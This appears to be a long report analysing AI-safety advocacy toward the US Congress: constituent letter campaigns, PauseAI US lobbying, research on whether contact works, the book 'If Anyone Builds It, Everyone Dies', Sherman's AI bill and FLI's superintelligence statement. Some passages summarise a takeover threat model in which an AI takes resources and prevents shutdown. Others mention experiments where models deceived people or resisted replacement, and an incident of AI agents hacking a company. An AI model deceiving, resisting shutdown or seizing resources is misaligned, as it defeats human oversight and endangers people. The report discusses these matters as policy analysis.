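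The total of 160,000 messages doesn't separate Britain from the United States. According to lgonza's assessment of the British campaign, ControlAI had a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and by May 2026 the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. Unless many other Britons used the tools without subscribing, roughly 150,000 of the messages went to the United States.

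If each American wrote to all three of their legislators, the average House office received about 115 messages and the average Senate office about 1,000. Over fourteen months, that is about two a week for a representative and sixteen for a senator. The messages were surely spread unevenly, since some states have far more people than others and campaigns produce bursts of mail. ControlAI has not published a breakdown by office.

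ControlAI's page about its American work later listed a total of over 195,000 messages urging "elected officials" to support legislation prohibiting superintelligence, without specifying the officials' country. If this total continues the earlier count, ControlAI's supporters sent about 35,000 messages between January and June 2026, or about 7,000 a month, compared with 11,000 a month before that. If the later total covers only Americans, the increase is closer to 45,000. In both cases, the monthly rate fell as ControlAI expanded its American briefings.

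The only estimate of what the messages achieved comes from lgonza, who credits them with five to ten British signatures, or one for every 1,000 or more emails. Even at 2,000 emails per supporter, 150,000 messages to Congress would have produced 75 supporters. ControlAI has not claimed nearly that many, though it also asked more of Congress than it had asked for in Britain.

### PauseAI US and its volunteers

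PauseAI US used some of the same tools but put more effort into training people to meet their representatives. In early 2025 it had local groups in nine cities, according to its *Nationwide Action Workshop*, a notice for an online session on contacting Congress. That April it was recruiting volunteers to lead more groups for five to ten hours a week, and *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* listed district meetings among their duties. By 2026 it had founded more than 50 groups in 25 states.

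PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, credited to Felix De Simone, is meant for people who have never lobbied. It tells them to request a meeting four to six weeks ahead and to call if they hear nothing for two weeks. District offices are easier to visit, but they mostly help constituents with problems such as benefits or passports, while the Washington office handles policy. The guide therefore recommends meeting with the Washington office, even online, over visiting the district office. A volunteer's later account, *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, recommends starting with the district office, where volunteers can often get a meeting within a week, and asking staff there for the name of the senator's AI staffer in Washington.

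The guide's sample meeting lasts half an hour:

- five minutes of introductions;
- ten minutes on the problem, including a personal story;
- five minutes on the request;
- ten minutes of questions about the member's views and priorities.

In the sample story, a parent is frightened for his child's future because experts think AI could threaten humanity's existence. The volunteer then asks the member to support a bill requiring outside evaluations of powerful AI systems. A volunteer without a bill to recommend can ask the member to make AI safety a priority and discuss it with colleagues. Neither request includes the pause that PauseAI US wants. This makes sense for a first meeting, since a staffer can act on a bill number. But a member who agreed to support the bill would have moved closer to CAIP's position than to PauseAI's.

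Much of the volunteers' calling in the summer of 2025 was about preemption. In May, PauseAI US (2025) asked supporters to tell their senators that they opposed a federal block on state AI laws and wanted a senator to challenge it under the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of certain budget bills. In June the group asked New Yorkers to call their governor in support of the state's RAISE Act. By late July it had counted over a thousand calls to representatives, about 500 of them against preemption. PauseAI US says the calls against preemption helped defeat the measure, but many larger organisations were also fighting it. Staff who logged these calls would have recorded constituents' opinions about state law, possibly without learning that the callers were worried about extinction.

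The true number of calls may have been higher, because volunteers had to report them through a Google form. PauseAI US tried to raise $10,000 for two years of software that would connect the calls and track them automatically. Its fundraising page shows $6,375 from nine supporters. By 2026 the group claimed more than 5,000 calls and emails, as well as 194 meetings with lawmakers.

PauseAI US does not say how many of the 194 meetings were with members of Congress or how many took place in 2025. Its guide tells volunteers that they will probably meet staff rather than members. Most of the meetings seem fairly recent, because PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), a fundraising plan from September of that year, mentions meetings with only "dozens of politicians in the US and abroad". The plan also says that the movement had not had much success with grassroots lobbying, and calls the movement's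 message "a tough, tough sell."

PauseAI US held its first national lobbying conference in Washington in April 2026. The programme in the group's *PauseCon US* listed workshops followed by visits to the offices of participants' representatives and senators, and a demonstration outside the Capitol. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes the conference as very good and favours more work like it. Older organisations have arranged such visits on a much larger scale. *Record Number of Members Visit U.S. Congress to Talk Tech Policy* (Noor Ahamed, 2025) describes a single lobbying event in April 2025 at which 329 engineers from 39 states held 240 meetings, more than PauseAI US has reported in total.

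### Experiments on state legislators

As with donations, the best evidence on whether constituent contact works comes from randomised experiments. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, ran two with coalitions trying to pass state bills. Only some legislators, picked at random, heard from constituents before the vote.

The first experiment, published in 2009, tested emails in New Hampshire. Legislators received an average of about three messages, and the campaign raised the share voting for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to the summary in *Writing Your Representatives*. Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan. Legislators who received at least one call asking them to support a bill were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the effect did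 not depend on the legislator's party or sex, or on how competitive the district was.

These are large effects from very few messages. PauseAI US used research like this to recruit, telling volunteers that even a handful of letters to a congressional office can have an impact. But New Hampshire is an extreme case. Its lower house has 400 members, who each represent about 3,300 people and have almost no staff to read their mail. A congressional district has about 760,000 people. Relative to population, three emails to a New Hampshire legislator are equivalent to about 700 to a member of the US House. That is six times as many as ControlAI's supporters sent the average House office in fourteen months.

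The experiments also concerned bills that were about to come to a vote. A New Hampshire legislator with no strong opinion still had to choose a side, and three emails might well have decided that choice. A member of Congress who received a letter in 2025 asking for a ban on superintelligence had no upcoming vote on one, so doing nothing would not look like a refusal.

Experiments with professional lobbyists have been less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports null effects from four field experiments in two state legislatures. Legislators may respond to constituents because constituents vote, and discount lobbyists because lobbyists are paid to persuade. This is only a guess, since the bills and legislatures also differed, but it gives groups that rely on professional briefings some reason to recruit constituents as well.

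### What congressional staff say about visits and form letters

The best-known evidence on Congress comes from surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. The foundation asked staff how much different kinds of contact would influence a member who had not reached a firm decision. In-person visits from constituents ranked highest. According to its *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 99 per cent of staff surveyed in 2004 said such visits would have "some" or "a lot" of influence, as did 97 per cent in 2010 and 94 per cent in 2015.

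A chart of the foundation's results in a training presentation by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations, allows a comparison with other methods:

| Contact with the Washington office | Staff who expected "some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| In-person visit from constituents | 97% |
| Individualised postal letter | 90% |
| Individualised email | 88% |
| Phone call | 86% |
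| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% |
| Form postal letter | 54% |
| Form email | 51% |

These answers suggest that PauseAI's visits are more effective than mass mailing, and that ControlAI gains little by printing its letters, since form letters score only three points higher on paper. However, the figures combine strong and weak influence. Only 46 per cent of staff chose "a lot" for face-to-face meetings, according to *We're Doing It Right!* by the anti-poverty group RESULTS.

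The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments because staff were predicting how a member would react to contact in general. Few people who work for an elected politician would say in a survey that constituents don't matter. The difference between personal and form messages is probably more reliable, since staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

### Copied text, outsiders and small numbers

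Form letters count for less partly because they have become so easy to send. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) describes the problem. In older theories, legislators could infer from a large number of letters that constituents cared, because producing them took a lot of work. Once an organisation can generate thousands of messages with little effort, the number is a much poorer guide to how strongly anyone feels.

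The remedy is to rewrite the template, which most of the tools allow. *My letter to my representatives* (2025), from that October, adapts a template from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The letter rewords parts of the argument but keeps the request for an international ban on superintelligence unchanged, because its writer thought people should coordinate on one thing to ask for. An office could still file the letter under a clear request, and anyone who read it would see that a constituent had thought about the subject. But rewriting takes time, and a campaign that insisted on it would get fewer letters. The organisers of PauseAI's workshop told volunteers that a personal touch "really helps" and also that lobbying is "a numbers game".

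Messages from outside a legislator's district often have no effect. In a study of state legislatures summarised in Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*, many offices discarded them. The web tools avoid this problem by asking for an address, but they don't help in districts where a group has no supporters. Nine local groups in nine cities could reach their own representatives and senators, but most House members would have heard nothing from them.

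Mail about AI extinction was also a tiny share of what congressional offices received. An average office handles more than 2,000 incoming messages a week and over 2,500 meetings a year, according to Indigov's *Welcome new members of the 119th Congress!* (2024). Indigov sells software for managing correspondence, so it has a reason to emphasise the burden. But even if the true number of messages were a quarter of that, ControlAI's two a week to an average House office would be 0.4 per cent of the mail. More immediate AI issues attracted people faster. A petition against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws had over 25,000 signatures by early June 2025, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025), though signing a petition takes less effort than writing to three offices.

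In a 2026 appeal for funding, PauseAI itself argued that policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk." ControlAI's 30,000 letter-writers could be the start of one. But even if they all lived in the United States, each House district would have about 70 of them, too few to worry a member except in a very close election.

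## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its use on Capitol Hill

Some of the people who wrote to Congress in late 2025 used a template from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published that September. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote it. In a newsletter before publication, MIRI called the book its major attempt to warn "the policy world and the general public about AI".

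### From trained systems to a global halt

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on the tasks they set, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read those numbers to find out what the model will aim for in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a sufficiently capable AI would have goals that nobody had chosen. It could be dangerous without hating people, because most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and harder to achieve if somebody can switch the system off. The AI would therefore have reasons to take resources from humans and stop them interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would win such a conflict easily, and they tell a story of one way it could kill everyone.

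Much of the book's argument depends on whether engineers could learn to control superintelligence by practising on weaker systems. Most technologies have become safe through trial and error. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that this approach would fail with superintelligence, because a method that works on an AI too weak to take over might not work on a stronger one, and nobody would survive the first serious failure to correct it. A reader who is more hopeful about learning from weaker systems can accept most of the earlier steps in the argument and still reject the claim in the title.

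*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international treaty. Governments would gather the chips that can train or run powerful new AI in places where inspectors from several countries could monitor them. The book suggests setting the threshold very low, so that nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. It also calls for a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and says the treaty's members should be ready to destroy a data centre if a country refuses to shut it down. A member of Congress who agreed could press the president to negotiate, but would have no obvious bill to vote for.

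### Endorsements and sales

Several people who endorsed advance copies had held security posts in Washington. MIRI's list included Suzanne Spaulding, who had led the Department of Homeland Security's work on cybersecurity; Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised the Obama administration on nuclear security. It also included the economist Ben Bernanke and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. Advocates can use such names with an office that has never heard of Yudkowsky, much as García Martínez used Hinton's with British parliamentarians. But the three security officials had all left the posts that made their names useful, and endorsing the book did not commit anyone to supporting a treaty.

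The book sold well. MIRI reported eighth and seventh places on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible named it one of the best books of 2025. MIRI had urged its supporters to order early, offering online events with the authors in return, and later said that the book might never have made the list without those supporters. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of interest among people new to the subject, but it was still useful in Washington, where a legislator could treat the book as something constituents might have heard of.

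### A bookshop talk and two known contacts

On 26 September 2025, Soares discussed the book with Wolfsthal at the Wharf branch of Politics and Prose, a Washington bookshop. The talk was at 7 p.m. and free to anyone who found a seat, according to an online notice, *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Wolfsthal, by then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, was a sensible choice for Washington because he had worked on arms control and non-proliferation at the National Security Council, and the book asks for a treaty with inspections. He had already endorsed the book, so he was unlikely to be a hostile questioner.

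There is no known attendance figure for the talk, and no legislator or staffer is known to have attended. Some staffers may have, since the shop is a short trip from the Capitol. But a public talk is an inefficient way to reach a particular office, because the aide who handles AI for a committee has to notice the event and spend a Friday evening there.

There is no public evidence that anyone briefed congressional offices on the book in 2025 or delivered copies to them. The authors may have held private meetings, which seldom leave a public record. The two known contacts with legislators became public in 2026.

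| Occasion | Date | Host or office | Known participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop talk | 26 September 2025 | Politics and Prose at the Wharf | Soares and Wolfsthal; audience unknown |
| Consultation on a bill | Probably by late February 2026 | Representative Brad Sherman | Soares; no staffers named |
| Briefing on superintelligence | Before 21 March 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | Sanders, Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers |

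MIRI is the main source for the briefing of Sanders, a Vermont independent, but did not say when or where it took place. Sanders himself released a nine-minute video of the meeting, which confirms that it happened, and a two-minute extract spread widely on Twitter. Advocates usually meet only staffers, so meeting a senator who then publicised their argument was a considerable success for the authors. It is less clear how much the book contributed, because other researchers took part and MIRI did not say what led to the invitation.

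Sanders later moved much closer to the book's position than Sherman has. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it in mid-September among bills awaiting formal introduction. No public evidence connects the bill to the briefing, which took place at least five months earlier. Between the briefing and the announcement, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, which gave legislators a reason to act unrelated to the authors.

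### Sherman's warning of 2007

Sherman, the California Democrat who took up the book most visibly, had worried about its subject for almost two decades. In a 2007 speech he called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He cited expert testimony to the House Science Committee that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or about 2032. He expected intelligent computers to help people design still more intelligent ones, in a feedback loop.

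He also anticipated the objection that a malevolent computer could do no harm while it stayed in a box. He said somebody would give it hands in return for a good stock tip. Yudkowsky and Soares share these worries, and in their story an AI also becomes more capable with the help of AI and gets people to do things for it.

Some members of the AI safety movement learned of this speech only in January 2026, after seeing Sherman with the book. They were dismayed to have overlooked him for so long. One explained that the movement had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody had been looking for sympathetic legislators. Another said that several organisations concerned with extinction had been in contact with Sherman's office in recent years. If so, Soares was not his only possible source of ideas about AI.

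Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the problem it raised, and said that the title told you everything. This was probably on 14 January, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on which he sits, held a hearing about winning the AI arms race against the Chinese Communist Party.

If it was, he was speaking against the purpose of the event. The chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had opened by arguing that AI helps to improve other AI, so whoever gets ahead in the race will get further ahead (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Mast was describing what researchers call recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that had alarmed Sherman in 2007, but he took it as a reason to go faster. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes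 that legislators will want to stop once they understand the loop.

Advocates were delighted by the image of Sherman holding the book. One said that a physical book, unlike a website, gives a politician something to wave. Another was reminded of Senator James Inhofe, who took a snowball onto the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming. The comparison is a little unkind to Sherman, but it is fair in that a prop attracts attention to a view the legislator already holds, whether or not that view has merit.

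### The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act

In late February Brad Sherman announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. His office says in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that the bill addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, not what people might do with AI as a tool. It would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme would work out how to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and any other way in which an AI system might set its own goals.

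Sherman argues that public money is needed because Silicon Valley has no interest in paying for this research. His office claims that companies do very little about catastrophic risks and spend money only on lesser harms, such as threats to privacy. This is an exaggeration. Anthropic, for one, has published experiments in which its own models deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced, and Sherman cites such experiments as part of his evidence that the danger is real. He is more convincing when he says that companies have reasons to play down a risk that might slow their business, and that the government needs its own expertise.

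The office then says that the book's title "summarizes" the risk and that Soares helped to develop the bill as a consultant. In the same statement, Sherman recalls that Elon Musk and others proposed a six-month pause in AI research in 2023. The pause didn't happen, he notes, "nor is any future pause likely." His office gives no exact sum, but he wants to start spending "a few million" dollars on defence against an AI system that might be more dangerous than China or Russia.

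It also does not give a bill number, a date of introduction or any cosponsors. The bill is missing from a list of more than a hundred AI measures from the current Congress that runs to mid-May 2026. Such lists have gaps, but Sherman may well have announced the bill without formally introducing it. There is no sign that a committee has considered it.

On 18 June, Sherman tried another route, drafting two amendments to a bill the House was preparing. The bill was more than a thousand pages long and was probably the annual defence authorisation. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed a "sense of Congress", a declaration with no legal force, that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research to control AI systems' ability to develop self-awareness, ambition and other traits. The list of traits is nearly identical to the one in his own bill.

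However, the grants and the NIST programme were gone, and the companies he had accused of neglecting the problem had become the government's partners. He was presumably looking for something the House might accept, because a member of the minority party has little chance of getting a new research programme into a defence bill, while a declaration requires no spending.

The other text, also called *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have widened one of the bill's definitions to cover AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control over critical infrastructure or essential government functions. It also listed misalignment, recursively self-improving AI, deception in pursuit of uncontrollable goals, and avoidance of shutdown. A definition can matter more than a declaration because it determines which systems the rest of a provision covers. Neither document shows whether the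 House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, let Sherman's go forward.

### What the book changed

Sherman was holding the book when he made his remark at the hearing, and it plainly influenced what he said. He could read its six-word title aloud, and its sales gave him a reason to mention it to colleagues. But he had been talking about uncontrolled AI since 2007 and might well have brought it up without the book. Advocates can count the remark as influence on how he made his case, but it is poor evidence that they changed his mind.

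The consultation on the bill is more significant. CAIP could not name the offices that accepted its edits, whereas Sherman's office itself named Soares as its adviser. The office stood to gain from naming him, because a bestselling author lends weight to a bill with no known cosponsors, but Soares could easily have contradicted a false claim. He very probably influenced the text in some way. The office does not say which provisions he suggested, or whether he asked for stronger ones that were left out.

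The bill differs sharply from the book on the main question of what to do about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building it, whereas Sherman would fund research while the companies continue their work. He tells his readers not to expect a pause. As he describes it, the programme would not let NIST block a model's release.

One could see the bill as a step towards the book's aim, because a treaty would need ways to recognise a dangerous system and NIST could begin developing them. Green-Lowe defended audits on similar grounds, and MIRI itself had welcomed Sherman's announcement.

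The opposing worry is that a small research budget lets Congress feel it has dealt with the problem. If the book is right about how little time is left, a research programme that starts from almost nothing would probably finish too late. Sherman's reasoning makes this worry more serious, because he presents research as what can be done without a pause, and never as preparation for one.

Sherman puts self-awareness first in his list of things to prevent. It matters much less to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires an AI that pursues goals skilfully, whether or not it has an inner life. Sherman's emphasis is closer to his 2007 speech, in which he wondered whether people would end up with HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*, or Data, the amiable android of *Star Trek*.

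The June definition is worded differently, using the terms "misalignment" and "shutdown avoidance". AI safety researchers use these terms, so whoever drafted the amendment had probably read their work or talked to them. The terms could have come from Soares or from one of the other organisations in touch with the office. The amendment also refers several times to "indicator properties", a phrase best known from research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Readers would not associate that phrase with MIRI, which suggests that Sherman's staff were drawing on several sources.

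### Does certainty cost credibility?

Many advocates would never have chosen the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 2023 statement on extinction, which Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, made a much weaker claim. Hinton, its most famous signatory, has usually put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between 10 and 20 per cent. An aide who reads that everyone will die, and then learns that Hinton thinks they probably won't, may decide that Yudkowsky and Soares are cranks. The aide may then also discount the next visitor who makes the more moderate claim that the risk is serious.

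The experience of Green-Lowe and García Martínez, who were both careful about how they opened meetings, supports this worry. A book can give the argument that a bare claim about extinction lacks, but most busy staffers will not read past the cover.

Soares disagreed with the cautious advocates. In the summer of 2025, as the endorsements came in, he published a post arguing that it was a good time to tell the truth about AI danger. He wanted people who work in AI policy to say what they believed without embarrassment, since listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a view and take it less seriously. He could point to a retired general and a former nuclear adviser who had read a very blunt book and endorsed it. The title is also more careful than it sounds, because it predicts only what would happen if someone built superintelligence with anything like current methods. The book is much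 less certain about when, or whether, anyone will.

The disagreement is also ethical. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. If they told a congressional office that the risk was modest and worth some research, they would be misleading it about their own opinion, and the office might reasonably choose a modest policy. Hinton can honestly give a lower figure, so he can be blunt without repeating the book's title.

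Sherman's use of the book gives Soares some support. He read the title aloud in front of his colleagues, and his office later printed it in an official statement, apparently without fear of ridicule. But Sherman was already convinced of the danger, and he left out the book's call for a halt. Stronger evidence would be a legislator who doubted the danger before reading the book and then changed her position, but no such case is publicly known. There is also no count of the offices that the title put off, since an aide who decides not to answer an author's email has no reason to announce it.

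## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its reception in Congress

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, about a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. The book's readers had to accept a prediction that many AI researchers reject, but people could sign the statement without thinking that extinction was likely.

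### Thirty words and a preamble

The 30-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Because the prohibition covers development, a company could not build a superintelligence, even one it kept in the laboratory. Both conditions must hold, so the ban would continue if scientists agreed on a safe method but the public still objected.

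In a longer preamble, FLI acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then says that many companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It lists worries ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to "potential human extinction". The 30-word statement itself doesn't mention extinction, so a person who feared only for jobs or civil liberties could sign it. As with ControlAI's British statement, a signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signatory believes about extinction.

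FLI did not address the statement to anyone by name. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* described it as aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta, and *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) also described it as a call for the AI companies to stop. But only a government can impose a prohibition, because a company can only stop its own work. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had written to the heads of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign, because he thought competition had trapped them. He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. The plan was to change public opinion first and for Congress to follow.

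The statement would have given even sympathetic legislators and their staff little to work with beyond a list of signatories. FLI attached no bill and proposed no agency, penalty or way of catching violators. It didn't specify which scientists had to agree before the ban could be lifted, or whether the ban should be American or worldwide. Leaving out these details made it easier to collect signatures, since almost any of them would have put somebody off.

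### The two statements of 2023

FLI had been more specific in March 2023, when it asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. None of the major companies complied, and the six-month deadline made the failure obvious. CBS News recalled that Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The 2025 statement has no deadline, which spares FLI the same embarrassment but also means that nobody has to respond by a particular date.

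The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction published later in 2023, called for no specific action. Its introduction describes it as a "succinct statement" meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the danger seriously. FLI evidently borrowed from this introduction, using both phrases for its own statement, which was meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence.

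Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could sign the 2023 sentence without changing their plans, but signing the 2025 statement would have meant calling for a ban on what they were trying to build. Neither signed it, nor did Musk. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, FLI still displayed comments from all three on the statement's website, along with comments from David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had not signed either. Campaigners could therefore show congressional offices that both critics and builders of superintelligence had called it dangerous.

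### From Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon

Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatures at the statement's launch. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 the same day, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed 15,000 by that evening. FLI listed 134,015 signatories by 17 June 2026, about four times as many as the pause letter had. Roughly nine-tenths of them had signed by the end of November 2025, according to FLI's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, so the campaign grew slowly after its first six weeks.

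A legislator can learn very little about her own voters from the total, because FLI gives no breakdown by country or district. If every signatory were American, the average House district would have about 300 of them. Many are certainly not American, and an earlier count included 5,000 names from a petition by Ekō, a separate campaign group.

The famous signatories were more useful in Washington. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, could vouch for the science. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck have large conservative audiences. Susan Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the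 broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, though the centre is an ally of FLI and organised one of the earlier statements.

A Republican office could take Bannon and Beck as a sign that some of Trump's own supporters wanted a ban. CBS saw their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to his movement. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, could reach religious conservatives. Moore was among Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher, as the article disclosed.) Reuters put the conservatives in its headline, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), and Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the statement to its own readers.

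To a Democratic office, Rice's name made the statement look respectable, while Mullen's made it look like a national security matter. The combination mattered to members of both parties because those who spoke up could deny that they were adopting the other party's cause.

But Bannon no longer worked for Trump, and the people who did were hostile. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a week before the launch. A Republican who followed Bannon would have opposed the administration on one of its main economic policies.

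The signatories also agreed on less than the list suggests. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later copy of FLI's launch release, collects their comments. Bengio wrote about how to advance safely towards superintelligence. Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about chatbots that groom children and sell advertising. All three could support a prohibition "not lifted before" certain conditions are met, because the wording doesn't require signatories to agree on whether it should ever be lifted.

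Most headlines about the statement focused on two of its signatories, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. A British prince's support can attract press coverage, but it gives members of Congress no particular reason to act.

### A quotation after five months

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped 12:01 a.m. Washington time, which was early enough for the morning news, but October was a bad month to seek Congress's attention. The federal government had been shut down since 1 October, and the House held no votes between 19 September and 12 November. Most members were in their districts, and House committees had largely stopped holding hearings.

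The shutdown cannot fully explain Congress's silence on the statement. Senators were in Washington, and representatives could have commented publicly from home. The government reopened on 12 November, but the earliest congressional document known to quote the statement dates from March 2026.

| Date | Legislators | Public act | Link to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2025 | Seven former members, from both parties | Signed it | Direct, but none still held office |
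| 25 March 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | Introduced a bill to halt data-centre construction | Quoted in the bill's findings |
| 24 June 2026 | Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced the House version | Same quotation |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence | No mention in their announcement |
| Mid-September 2026 | Sanders, Casar and others | Spoke, or were due to speak, at an FLI event in Washington | Same organiser |

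The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions the seven former members of Congress who signed but doesn't name them. Neither the institute nor the launch coverage named any sitting member as a signatory, though several British and European parliamentarians signed. Former members can help advocates get access in Washington, but they can't vote on bills and don't face re-election.

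In its newsletters from the two months after the launch, FLI reported no floor speech, letter or hearing question that cited the statement. FLI would probably have mentioned one it knew of, but a member of Congress may have cited the statement in remarks that nobody publicised.

In its newsletter at the end of November, FLI urged American readers to contact their representatives about the proposed federal block on state AI laws, and gave them a form for doing so. On superintelligence, it asked them only to sign the statement and share it. The block was an immediate threat, so this was probably a sensible use of supporters' time. But it meant that many readers who cared about superintelligence wrote to Congress, if at all, about the block.

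The first quotation of the statement appears in Sanders's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill opens with 16 findings about what technology leaders and experts had said. The last finding reproduces the statement almost word for word, without naming FLI. It attributes the words to Hinton, Bengio "and other technology leaders", omitting Bannon, Rice and the others FLI had recruited to show that the cause was nonpartisan.

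The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to:

- have the government approve AI products before release;
- share the economic gains with workers;
- protect electricity bills, the environment and nearby communities.

None of these resembles FLI's two conditions. Most of the other findings concern jobs and the wealth of technology executives, and the bill quotes FLI's 2023 pause letter at about four times the length it gives the statement. The statement influenced the wording of one finding, but there is no sign that it changed what the bill would do. Yudkowsky and Soares had also briefed Sanders by then, so he had more than one source for the argument.

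Ocasio-Cortez repeated the finding in a House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When she and Sanders presented the plan in March, the AP judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

The ban that Sanders and Casar announced in September is much closer to what FLI's signatories had requested. However, the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied on that summer's hacking by AI agents and on AI companies' promises about pausing.

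FLI had better access to Congress by then. The schedule for its Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event in Washington, included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Democrats such as Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Don Beyer and Bill Foster, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Bannon was also due to speak. The statement may have helped FLI bring together such a mixed group, but after the hacking many politicians wanted to be heard on the subject.

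Congress responded far more quickly to a different open letter. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it on 4 August (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The office of Rep. Whitesides then presented a bill, which he led with the Republican Pat Harrigan, as a direct response to the letter. The bill would help federal evaluators find out how far AI systems are being used to build their successors.

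Legislators are therefore willing to back open letters about AI. They may have given more weight to warnings from people inside the companies, or found the request easier to support than a ban. Gottheimer also cited the recent hacking, which FLI could not have cited in October 2025.

### Not a ban "in the usual sense"

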